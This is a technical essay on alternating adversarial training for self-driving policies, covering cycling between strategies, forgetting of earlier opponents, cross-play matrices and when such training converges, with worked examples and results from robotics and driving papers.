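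### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Training does not cycle in every game. If drivers rank in the same order against all traffic, a driver that does better against the latest adversary also does better against earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this kind of progress from the cycling found in games like rock-paper-scissors.

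They consider games in which both players choose from the same set of agents, and write $\phi(v, w)$ for the score of agent $v$ against agent $w$. A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ and the score is the difference in ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In a transitive game, the same agent is best whichever opponent is used for training. A game is *cyclic* if every agent's average score against all the others is zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average score against the whole set, and the cyclic part is what remains of each pairwise score after subtracting the difference between the two agents' ratings.

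Their theorem does not cover driving directly, because a driving policy and an adversary have different jobs and cannot swap places. Balduzzi and colleagues leave such games, including predator against prey, outside their analysis. But the same bookkeeping works on any table of results. One can write

$$J(\mu, \nu) = m + a(\mu) - b(\nu) + c(\mu, \nu),$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a$ is the driving policy's general skill, $b$ is the adversary's general skill, and $c$ is what depends on the particular pairing.

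In the merging game with two choices, the average success rate is 0.575. Merging behind raises it by 0.025, and merging ahead lowers it by the same amount. Closing the front gap lowers it by 0.075, and closing the rear gap raises it by the same amount. The pairing term adds 0.275 when the driver picks the open gap and subtracts 0.275 when the driver picks the closed one.

If the pairing term were zero, each side's best response would be the same against every opponent, and alternation would finish after one round. A nonzero pairing term is harmless if it does not change which option is best. In a table with two choices on each side, best responses cycle only if the pairing term is larger than both skill terms, and here it is much larger. A real driving simulator has far more policies, and skills such as staying in lane help against any traffic, so the relative sizes of these terms could be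 quite different.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the amount of cycling also changes with skill. They represent a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Mediocre players have many styles that beat one another in circles, while the best players have few weaknesses left to exploit.

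They tested the idea by sampling about 1,000 agents for each of several board games, and the results fitted the shape. They also ran a simple learning procedure on these agents. It kept a small population of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game, and in almost all of them training reached the strongest strategies once the population passed a critical size. Alternating training keeps only one opponent, which is the smallest possible population.

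If driving has the same structure, cycling should be worst for half-trained policies and fade as they improve. Starting from a competent driver, as Ma and colleagues did for lane changing, would then avoid some of the cycling. This is speculative, because Czarnecki and colleagues studied games that people play for fun and found that some artificial games do not have this structure. In Blotto, where players divide a budget between several battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill.

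### Can drivers simply watch each other?

Driving differs from rock-paper-scissors in that cars move gradually and in plain view, so a good driver can wait to see which gap is closing and then take the other one. In the merging game, this deterministic rule succeeds 80% of the time when the front gap closes and 90% when the rear gap closes. It therefore guarantees a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 58% for the equilibrium.

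The objection has solid theory behind it. If players move one at a time and see everything, then in any finite zero-sum game both sides have an optimal strategy without randomness, which one can find by working backwards from the end. But the driving policy gets 0.8 only if the adversary has to commit first:

| Who commits first | Best guaranteed success, two choices | With waiting added |
|---|---|---|
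| Adversary | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both at once | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| Driving policy | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In a typical simulator, both sides choose an action at every time step without seeing the other's choice. When steps are short, a car can correct most wrong guesses a moment later. Once the car is too far into a merge to turn back, it can no longer correct a wrong guess, so an adversary that waits until then effectively moves second. In the CARRL method of Wei and colleagues, the attacker moves second by design. It sees the acceleration the driving policy would choose given the true observation before it decides whether to falsify that observation.

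Hidden intentions have a similar effect. The driving policy observes the other car's position and speed, but a driver who will brake in two seconds can look exactly like one who won't, so the policy has to act on a guess. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or have imperfect information.

The network's design may also keep the policy cycling. A policy without memory that receives speeds but not accelerations cannot detect braking until the speed has changed. If it never learns to detect a closing gap, it is again limited to always merging ahead or always merging behind, and the cycle returns. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning may fail to find a best response even in a transitive game, because it gets stuck in a local optimum or the network cannot represent the best policy.

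A deeper problem with the objection is that training may not find a good deterministic policy even if one exists, as the waiting example showed. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full visibility does not remove cycles. In noughts and crosses and Go, players take turns and see the whole board, yet both games contain long cycles of deterministic strategies.

Their proof constructs such a cycle. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number, reads the opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose according to a fixed table. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has room for at least $2^{1000}$. Nobody would play this way on purpose, and a learning algorithm is unlikely to find these strategies by chance, but the proof shows that a game with full visibility can still have cycles.

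A driving policy can watch the other car, which probably makes cycling less common than in rock-paper-scissors, especially when the adversary follows a trajectory fixed in advance, as in CAT. But this does not rule out cycling when the adversary reacts.

### Evidence from driving and other control tasks

No published driving study appears to show strategies recurring from round to round. To show this, researchers would have to identify the attack used in each round, see the adversary return to an attack it had dropped, and find the driving policy failing against that attack again. A cross-play matrix of saved driving policies and adversaries would help.

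The swings in success rate between 0.2 and 0.9 in the merging game are not enough to show cycling. The rate would also rise in each driving phase and fall in each adversary phase if both sides kept improving.

The driving papers mostly describe problems other than cycling. Mei and colleagues name two obstacles to training against the worst case: scenes of the wrong difficulty and collapse into overcautious driving. Huang and colleagues' failed highway merge ended in a permanent block rather than a cycle. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports that driving policies tend to do best against the scene generator they trained with. Cycling requires such specialisation, but the paper compares different generators, not successive rounds.

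*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* comes closest to addressing cycling. It says zero-sum training is prone to instability and "mode collapse", in which the adversary settles on unrealistic attacks. It also says the driving policy's failures move steadily towards rarer situations during training. That would be progress, since cycling would bring the old failures back.

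Its method, ADV-0, should weaken cycles because it trains the driving policy against a mixture of attacks. It draws the adversarial car's trajectory from a set of candidates, each with probability proportional to $\exp(-\hat{J}/\tau)$, where $\hat{J}$ is the driving policy's estimated return and $\tau$ is a temperature. More harmful trajectories are more likely to be drawn, but the others still appear.

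Whether this is enough depends on the temperature. In the merging game with waiting, a driving policy that plays a best response each time still switches between merging ahead and merging behind forever when the rule is applied with $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 2$, the mixture is even enough that the policy chooses to wait. The scale of $\tau$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so these values do not carry over to a real simulator.

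Outside driving, *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one drone to keep another in view while the other tried to escape. Both sides updated at the same time, each against the other's latest version. In one run, the pursuer saved at update 10,000 kept the evader from the same update in view 73% of the time, but the final pursuer, from about update 30,000, kept that evader in view only 54% of the time. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. Against the final evaders, however, the final pursuers reached 91% in the first run and 79% in the second.

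This looks like part of a cycle, with each side adapting to its current opponent and getting worse against an old one. Tang and colleagues do not show either drone returning to an earlier strategy, so it is not a full cycle. The pursuer from update 10,000 also had an advantage because it had just trained against that evader.

The clearest comparison comes from You Shall Not Pass, a simulated zero-sum game in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Experimenters took a runner that was evenly matched with an ordinary blocker, froze the runner's policy, and trained a new blocker against it from scratch. The new blocker won without touching the runner. It moved strangely on the ground, and the runner fell over, apparently because it had come to rely on irrelevant details of its opponent's pose.

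*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* reports that the retrained runner beat the strange blocker it had trained against but did worse against the ordinary one, and that repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat it. Training against both the ordinary and the strange blocker restored the runner's performance against each, but another new blocker beat this runner too. That last blocker lost to the original runner.

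Put together, these results have the same structure as the merging game:

| | First strange blocker | Second strange blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original runner | loses | wins |
| Retrained runner | wins | loses |

If training had only these four policies to choose from, alternating best responses would go round for ever.

The experimenters then alternated training for many rounds, with longer and longer phases. With one runner and one blocker, the results swung back and forth without settling. When the runner also faced the ordinary blocker in half its episodes, the scores became stable. With five learning blockers plus the ordinary one, the runner usually lost. The experimenters suggest that the runner's network, which was no larger than each opponent's, had trouble handling six opponents.

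They also took saved policies from the runs with the ordinary blocker, played them against each other, and found loops in which each policy beat the next. The loops were weak, and in the closest matchup the winner won only about 54% of the time, which could easily be chance if the number of test games was small. A loop among saved policies also doesn't prove that training cycled through them, and the blockers kept finding new tricks, including doing the splits. The experiments therefore give good evidence that best responses can form a cycle in a continuous control task, but weaker evidence that alternating training repeats one.

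## Forgetting earlier opponents

To measure how much of its defence against an earlier adversary a driving policy has forgotten, engineers need saved copies of both sides. Let $\mu_i$ be the driving policy at the end of its training phase in round $i$, and let $\nu_j$ be the frozen adversary it trained against in round $j$. Write $M_{ij}$ for the success rate of $\mu_i$ against $\nu_j$. By round $T$, the policy's loss against adversary $j$ is

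$$F_j(T) = M_{jj} - M_{Tj}.$$

The first term is the success rate immediately after training against that adversary, and the second is the success rate now. If the first term was low, the policy had no defence to forget. A training log does not contain the second term because the program never runs $\nu_j$ after round $j$.

### Lost skills and changed choices

Forgetting can happen without cycling. Suppose an adversary first cuts in from the left, then switches to braking late, then to drifting across the lane marking, and never repeats an attack. While the driving policy learns to handle the drifting car, it loses its defence against the cut-in. Neither side has returned to an earlier strategy, and the policy may even have improved overall.

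In a cycle like the one in the merging game, the policy's success rate against an earlier attack falls, but this does not always mean that the network has lost a skill. The policy might still be able to merge both ahead and behind, and have changed only which of the two it chooses. The success rate falls just as far as if it had lost the manoeuvre, but retraining against the old adversary can help distinguish the two cases. A policy that has only changed its choice should recover within a few updates, while one that has lost the manoeuvre may need almost as long as it took to learn it the first time.

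The distinction affects the choice of remedy because training against old adversaries can keep a policy from forgetting a manoeuvre, but it cannot make a single fixed choice work against two attacks that require opposite choices.

### How training overwrites a defence

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations. Suppose some of them determine how hard the car brakes for anything close ahead. Training against an adversary that brakes late pushes those weights towards hard braking. The next adversary follows closely behind, and training against it pushes them towards gentle braking. The network could learn to brake hard except when another car is close behind, but only if it trains on both kinds of episode. If it trains against the second adversary alone, braking gently everywhere is enough.

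In symbols, let $\theta$ be the driving policy's weights and $J_j(\theta)$ its return against adversary $j$. A long phase against that adversary ends near a peak of $J_j$, at weights $\theta_j$, where the gradient is close to zero. If the next phase moves the weights by $\Delta$, the return against the old adversary changes by roughly

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_j\,\Delta,$$

where $H_j$ describes how sharply $J_j$ falls away from the peak in each direction. The first small steps therefore cost very little, but moving twice as far in the same direction costs four times as much. Once the weights have moved, the gradient of $J_j$ points back towards the old defence. Estimating that gradient takes data from adversary $j$, and strict alternation collects none.

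*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) shows forgetting in a simulated car park with no adversary. A car trained on four tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular parking, two kinds of diagonal parking, and parallel parking. With PPO, which discards its data after each update, success at perpendicular parking collapsed as soon as training moved on to the next task. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of one million transitions, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had lost half of its perpendicular-parking data, and the remaining half made up a quarter of its contents.

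Missing data is a better explanation than a shortage of network capacity. When Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random for each episode, the same algorithms learned all four about as well as they had learned each one separately. (None of them learned parallel parking well under either arrangement.)

Stored data probably helps less in alternating training than in the car park, where the policy is given the space it must park in, so old transitions remain correct for the old task. Two adversaries can look the same until one attacks, so a large buffer may preserve old defences but slow the learning of new ones with stale data.

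Nolle and colleagues also tried to protect the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, $F_i$ estimates how much those tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a cheap substitute for the missing data, since it approximates the curved peak in the formula above. It helped only a little. Averaged over the first three tasks, plain PPO's performance dropped by 0.904 between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence. The best penalty setting reduced the drop to 0.764.

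Reinforcement learning does not always cause this much forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it caused less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example outputs, on language-model and simulated robot tasks. Across both methods, the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities had moved from the old ones. If the same holds for driving, a phase that requires only a small change in behaviour should cause much less forgetting than one against a completely new kind of attack.

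### The fine-tuning experiment in *Adversarial Policies*

In an early experiment with a learned opponent, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) used You Shall Not Pass, the runner-and-blocker game from the previous section. They took a published runner that had trained for at least 680 million steps against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, froze it, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The blocker's reward depended only on who won.

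The new blocker won 87% of games against the runner without ever standing up, compared with 48% for the ordinary blocker. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the runner's losses.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained two copies of the runner. One faced only the adversarial blocker, while the other faced either the adversarial or the ordinary blocker, picked at random at the start of each episode. Both copies learned to resist the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But they report that the copy trained only against the adversary "catastrophically forgets" how to play the ordinary blocker. The copy trained against both did better, losing to the ordinary blocker in 57% of games.

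That is still nine percentage points worse than the original runner. With 1,000 games per pairing, the gap is too large to be chance in the games, though another training run might give a different figure. Lack of practice against the ordinary blocker can't be the whole explanation, because this runner met it in about half of its episodes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. If so, some of the nine points were lost because the new runner gave up those cues, and more rehearsal would not recover them without bringing back the weakness.

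Neither defence held against new blockers, which were trained against the two retrained runners and won at least as often as the first blocker had. The new blockers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging because the new blockers had to interfere physically instead of just confusing the runner.

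According to Gleave and colleagues, the new blockers also beat the original runner, but *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* reports that its last blocker lost to the original runner. If a new blocker beats both the old and the new runner, then the blockers have found another weakness, and the four policies in the previous section do not form a loop. This would be forgetting without cycling, because the runner trained on one adversary has still forgotten the ordinary blocker.

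The result is several years old and comes from one runner in one game, although *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* found the same loss. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because in driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver may have no defence against a car trying to hit it, so a low score against such an adversary may not be due to forgetting.

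### Earlier attacks and ordinary driving

Driving papers often use "catastrophic forgetting" in a slightly different sense, for a policy that gets worse in ordinary traffic after training on dangerous scenes. The mechanism is the same, but either kind of forgetting can occur without the other. Skill in ordinary traffic is also easier to preserve, because recorded traffic can always be mixed into training, whereas earlier attacks are available only if someone saved them.

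*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* says that its scenario generator, SAGE, alleviates catastrophic forgetting. SAGE combines two trajectory models, one trained mainly for realism and one mainly for aggression, by averaging their weights in adjustable proportions. During training, the traffic becomes more aggressive, and the share of adversarial episodes rises from 10% at the start to 90% by the halfway point.

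The evidence for the claim is a test in recorded traffic at the end of training, on scenes kept out of the training set:

| Traffic used in training | Route completed | Crash rate | Speed compared with training on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 77% | 16% | 3% faster |
| CAT | 67% | 18% | 20% slower |
| Recordings only | 72% | 23% | – |
| Rule-based attacks | 63% | 13% | 34% slower |

The SAGE policy drove at least as well in ordinary traffic as a policy trained without adversaries, which is good evidence that its adversarial training did no net harm there. But these are all final scores, so they can't show whether any policy's performance dropped during training, as it would with forgetting. The lower completion rates of the CAT and rule-based policies could come from excessive caution, since both drove slowly and crashed less than the policy trained on recordings. It is also unclear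 whether the gradual schedule explains SAGE's result, because the paper's ablations vary how the generator learned but not how its scenes enter training.

The test does not measure how well the policy handles earlier attacks. SAGE's schedule keeps at least a tenth of episodes free of attacks, so the policy keeps training on ordinary driving, but the mild attacks from early in training gradually disappear. The paper also tests its policy on attacks from CAT and from the rule-based generator, but those attacks are unfamiliar to the policy, so they can't show whether it has forgotten ones it used to handle. A direct test would take little extra work. It would save the trajectories that SAGE generates a fifth of the way through training, then replay them to the policy from that time and to the final one.

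*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting over time. Its method, R2SE, starts with a driving system trained to imitate human drivers. It finds the 1% of scenes that the system handles worst, freezes the original weights, and uses reinforcement learning to train small sets of add-on weights for those scenes. While driving, R2SE uses the add-ons only when its uncertainty estimate indicates that the situation resembles those hard scenes.

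Their forget rate is the share of test cases in which the score falls from one training step to the next:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(M_i < M_i^{\text{prev}}\right).$$

R2SE's forget rate was 41% lower than that of reinforcement learning applied to the whole planning network. Retraining the whole network raised the average score slightly, from 87.0 to 87.9 out of 100, so the average alone would have hidden the losses that the forget rate counts. But the forget rate treats a tiny decline and a new crash equally, so Liu and colleagues report extreme changes separately.

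*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks forgetting in language models in a similar way. It follows individual test questions through a training run and records gains separately from losses that the model never recovers. Replay reduced the unrecovered losses in both mathematics and coding.

R2SE's figures come from recorded scenes in which the other vehicles do not react, so they cannot show whether a policy can still handle an earlier adversary. The same metric would be easy to use for that purpose if each test case paired a stored adversary with a starting scene. The design might also work for adversarial training. Training on a new attack would leave the original weights unchanged, so R2SE could lose an old skill only by using the add-ons in the wrong situation.

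A drop in performance when the task changes shows that the new task is unfamiliar, not that the policy has forgotten the old one. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched them to another. (Their method, SAGE, is unrelated to the scenario generator of the same name.) Under standard reinforcement learning, success dropped sharply at the switch, but this drop was on the new route. To measure forgetting, one would have to test the policy on the first route again.

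### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers who simulate evolution faced this measurement problem long before deep reinforcement learning. When pursuers and evaders evolve together, a pursuer's score can stay level because neither side is improving or because both are. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the current best individual against ancestral opponents, the best from earlier generations.

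A cross-play matrix extends this to every pairing of saved policies. Suppose driving policy D1 trains against adversary A1, then adversary A2 trains against D1, then D2 trains against A2, and so on for four rounds. The made-up numbers below are the driving policy's success rates. Those on the diagonal were measured at the end of each driving phase, and those immediately to its right at the end of the adversary's next phase. Every number below the diagonal comes from a test against an earlier opponent.

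With steady progress, the matrix might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| D4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Every column rises from top to bottom, so each new driving policy does better than the last against every adversary.

With forgetting:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
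|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| D4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first column now falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The policy has lost most of its defence against A1, although it has improved against later adversaries.

With cycling:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
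| D2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| D3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| D4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The matrix has repeating rows and columns, and the clearest sign is in the upper right, where D1 scores 0.80 against A3, an adversary from two rounds later. An old driving policy can do that well only if the later adversary has returned to something like an old attack or has become weaker. Tests against earlier opponents alone would miss this because they cover only the part of the matrix below the diagonal.

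The training return is identical in all three cases. It reaches 0.80 at the end of every driving phase and falls to 0.40 after every adversary phase. Other summaries tell some of the cases apart:

| | Progress | Forgetting | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after each driving phase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success after each adversary phase | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D4's average change against A1 to A3 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
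| D4's lowest success rate | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The third row is backward transfer, which Nolle and colleagues used for parking. It separates progress from forgetting and cycling, but cannot separate those two from each other.

Four rounds may also be too few to tell cycling from forgetting. If a cycle takes ten rounds, the first four can look like forgetting because no attack has had time to return.

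### Why one rating is not enough

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players, gives each player one number. If a driving policy has rating $R_D$ and an adversary has rating $R_A$, the policy's predicted success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_A - R_D)/400}}.$$

When ratings are fitted to the forgetting matrix, the driving policy's rating rises every round, and D4 is rated about 165 points above D1. The fitted ratings predict that D4 succeeds against A1 about 67% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. In the cycling matrix, all four driving policies get the same rating, and so do all four adversaries. The predicted success rate is therefore 60% in every cell, although no cell has that value. The ratings would also be flat if both sides had stopped learning.

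Elo fails here because it gives each player one number, which can represent general skill but not the pairing term (the part of a result that depends on which two players meet). Forgetting one attack and cycling between attacks both appear mainly in that term.

Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. This masked runner won 22% of its games against the ordinary blocker, compared with 53% for the unmasked runner. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the masked runner won 99%, compared with 14% for the unmasked one. If each runner played both blockers equally often, the masked runner would have the higher Elo rating.

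### A measured matrix and its limits

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* alternates between training a controller for a two-turbine wind farm and training an adversary that falsifies the farm's sensor readings. Each new controller trains for 250,000 steps against only the latest adversary. The experimenters tested every controller against every adversary, and also with accurate sensors and with ordinary random errors.

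Scores in the extra columns fell at different times. The controller from iteration 6 had forgotten how to deal with random errors, and the one from iteration 9 had forgotten how to work with accurate sensors. A single average over all conditions could have hidden both losses. In many other cells, a low score is not evidence of forgetting, because the adversaries usually beat even the controllers that had just trained against them.

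The experimenters also used the matrix to choose a controller. They picked the one with the best average against all the adversaries from its own training run, which was number 7, not the last. In its worst matchup in the final comparison, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines without coordinated control. A controller trained only with random errors lost 39% in its worst matchup. Forgetting during training therefore need not ruin the result if the experimenters save and test checkpoints. According to the paper, results vary a great deal between training runs, and each cell averages only five test episodes.

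The adversaries also forgot, as later ones disrupted a fixed, hand-designed controller less than the first one had. This makes scores on the diagonal harder to interpret, since a controller's score can rise simply because its opponent has become weaker. Adding a few fixed reference controllers as extra rows makes such a decline visible.

When each cell is measured over few episodes, chance variation can look like forgetting. A success rate of 0.80 measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference between two such cells has a standard error of nearly 0.06. An apparent drop of 0.10 could easily be chance. Running 400 episodes per cell halves these standard errors. For a training run of 100 rounds, saving both sides every tenth round gives 10 checkpoints per side, or 100 cells. Testing them all takes 40,000 episodes, which is practical in a fast traffic simulator.

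Even a large and precise matrix covers only saved adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests each agent against 2,328 learned attackers and finds that an agent with a good average return can still fail catastrophically against a few of them. The attack settings that work best against one defence often fail against another, so engineers need to tune new attackers for each policy they test. In the progress matrix above, D4 scores at least 0.80 against every saved adversary. But each new adversary so far has cut the latest driving policy's success rate to 0.40, and A5 might well do the same to D4.

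## When alternation converges

In the merging game, each side's best response jumps from one extreme to the other when the opponent's behavior crosses a threshold. Alternation can still converge if the objective has the right curvature, if one side learns much faster than the other, or if a penalty stops best responses from jumping. Convergence has been proved under each of these conditions, but driving only partly satisfies them.

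### Convex–concave objectives

Many convergence proofs assume a *convex–concave* objective, here meaning that $J$ is concave in the driving policy's parameters and convex in the adversary's. Neither side can then get stuck in a local optimum against a fixed opponent. But this alone doesn't make alternation converge. Alternating gradient steps on $f(x,y) = xy$, the simplified form of the merging game, circle the equilibrium forever even though the function is convex–concave.

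For the policies themselves to converge, the objective needs some curvature. Suppose each side pays a small penalty for moving away from the centre:

$$f(x, y) = xy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2.$$

The alternating updates become

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(y_t - \tau x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta(x_{t+1} + \tau y_t).$$

For small steps, each step now multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about $1 - \eta\tau$. With $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, the distance roughly halves in each cycle of 63 steps.

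Driving does not have a convex–concave objective, because the return is not concave in a network's weights or in the action probabilities. Suppose a car has to choose the same side of an obstacle at two successive moments, and each time chooses left with probability $p$. It succeeds with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1 but 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. The convex–concave assumption does hold for mixtures of whole policies, because the expected return is linear in the proportions. Ordinary alternating training keeps only one policy per side, so it has no mixture to adjust.

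### A much faster adversary

If the adversary finishes learning before the driving policy has changed noticeably, training the driving policy increases its worst-case return, $\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)$, which doesn't depend on what the adversary did earlier.

In the merging game, the worst-case success rate is $0.4 + 0.5p$ when the probability $p$ of merging ahead is below 4/11, and $0.8 - 0.6p$ when it is above. This function has a single peak, at 4/11. A driving policy that takes small steps moves towards the peak from either side and ends within about one step of it, even though the adversary keeps switching between the two gaps. If the policy can also wait for a later gap, small steps lead it close to always waiting, the safe option that full best responses never reach.

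Some theory extends this to longer games. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a 2020 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that two independent policy-gradient learners can reach an equilibrium when one learning rate is much smaller than the other. The proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

In driving, the condition is hard to meet because every small change to the driving policy calls for a newly trained adversary. CAT comes closest to meeting it, since it can pick a new attack from its 32 fixed trajectories within seconds. A fast adversary can also leave the driving policy with no signal to learn from. In the failed highway merge of Huang and colleagues, every nearby driving policy had the same terrible worst case, so training had no gradient to follow.

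### Softened best responses

A *softened* best response gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. It is the exact best response when a player also earns a bonus, scaled by $\tau$, for keeping its choices random. When the opponent changes slightly, the response shifts gradually instead of jumping.

In the merging game with two choices, let $q$ be the probability that the adversary closes the front gap, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The softened responses are

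$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1.1p - 0.4}{\tau}\right), \qquad p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5 - 1.1q}{\tau}\right).$$

Starting from a policy that always merges ahead, full softened responses give these sequences:

| Round | $p$, with $\tau = 0.5$ | Adversary's reply $q$ | $p$, with $\tau = 0.1$ | Adversary's reply $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
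| 2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At the higher temperature, the policies spiral in to a fixed point. At the lower one, the original cycle is back almost unchanged. Near the fixed point, one round multiplies any deviation by

$$-\frac{1.21\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{\tau^2}.$$

The factor is about −0.30 at a temperature of $\tau = 0.5$, so the error changes sign and shrinks by about 70% each round. Below a temperature of about 0.27, the factor's magnitude exceeds 1, and the error grows until the policies cycle.

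The fixed point differs from the equilibrium of the original game. At $\tau = 0.5$, the driving policy merges ahead 45% of the time instead of 36%, which lowers its guaranteed success rate from 0.58 to 0.53. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias, but only down to the point where cycling starts. At $\tau = 0.27$, the guaranteed success rate is about 0.555. Lower temperatures become usable if each update takes a small step towards the softened response instead of moving all the way to it. For example, in the curved version of $xy$, any positive $\tau$ works if the steps are small enough.

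The result also depends on which side softens. If only the adversary does, and the driving policy keeps taking exact best responses, the cycle continues until $\tau$ reaches about 2.2. By then the adversary is choosing almost uniformly at random. The driving policy settles on always merging behind, and a new adversary without softening can cut its success rate to 0.4.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already reward randomness, but in driving this usually widens the bell curve around a single steering command, which can't replace a mixed strategy.

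### Policy iteration in zero-sum Markov games

The merging game has only one decision. In a longer game, the value of an action also depends on how both sides will play later, so alternation can fail in another way.

*Policy iteration* solves one-player problems by computing the long-run value of the current policy, then choosing the best action in each state given those values, and repeating. Two classic schemes extend it to zero-sum Markov games. Both take an estimate $V$ of the driving policy's future return and turn each state into a small table game with entries

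$$A_s(a^1,a^2) = r(s,a^1,a^2) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,V(s').$$

Both methods solve each table for its equilibrium and use the resulting mixtures as the new policies. For $V$, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969) use the return that the current pair of policies earns, while Hoffman and Karp (1966) use the return of the current driving policy against an adversary that best-responds to it. Hoffman and Karp worked with a class of games scored by average reward per step, and others later adapted their method to discounted returns, as *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) recounts.

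Van der Wal showed in 1978 that Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's scheme can cycle. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers for a classic counterexample with two states, one of which ends the game. The numbers below have their signs flipped so that the driving policy maximises, and the discount factor is 0.75.

| | Adversary plays $u_1$ | Adversary plays $u_2$ |
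|---|---|---|
| Driving policy plays $a_1$ | reward 3, game continues | reward 6, game ends with probability 2/3 |
| Driving policy plays $a_2$ | reward 2, game continues | reward 1, game continues |

Suppose the current pair is $(a_1, u_1)$.

1. If both sides keep playing this way, the return is $3/(1-0.75) = 12$.
2. With $V = 12$, the table's entries are 12 and 9 for $a_1$, and 11 and 10 for $a_2$. Its equilibrium is $(a_2, u_2)$.
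3. That pair earns only $1/(1-0.75) = 4$.
4. With $V = 4$, the entries are 6 and 7 for $a_1$, and 5 and 4 for $a_2$. The equilibrium is $(a_1, u_1)$ again.

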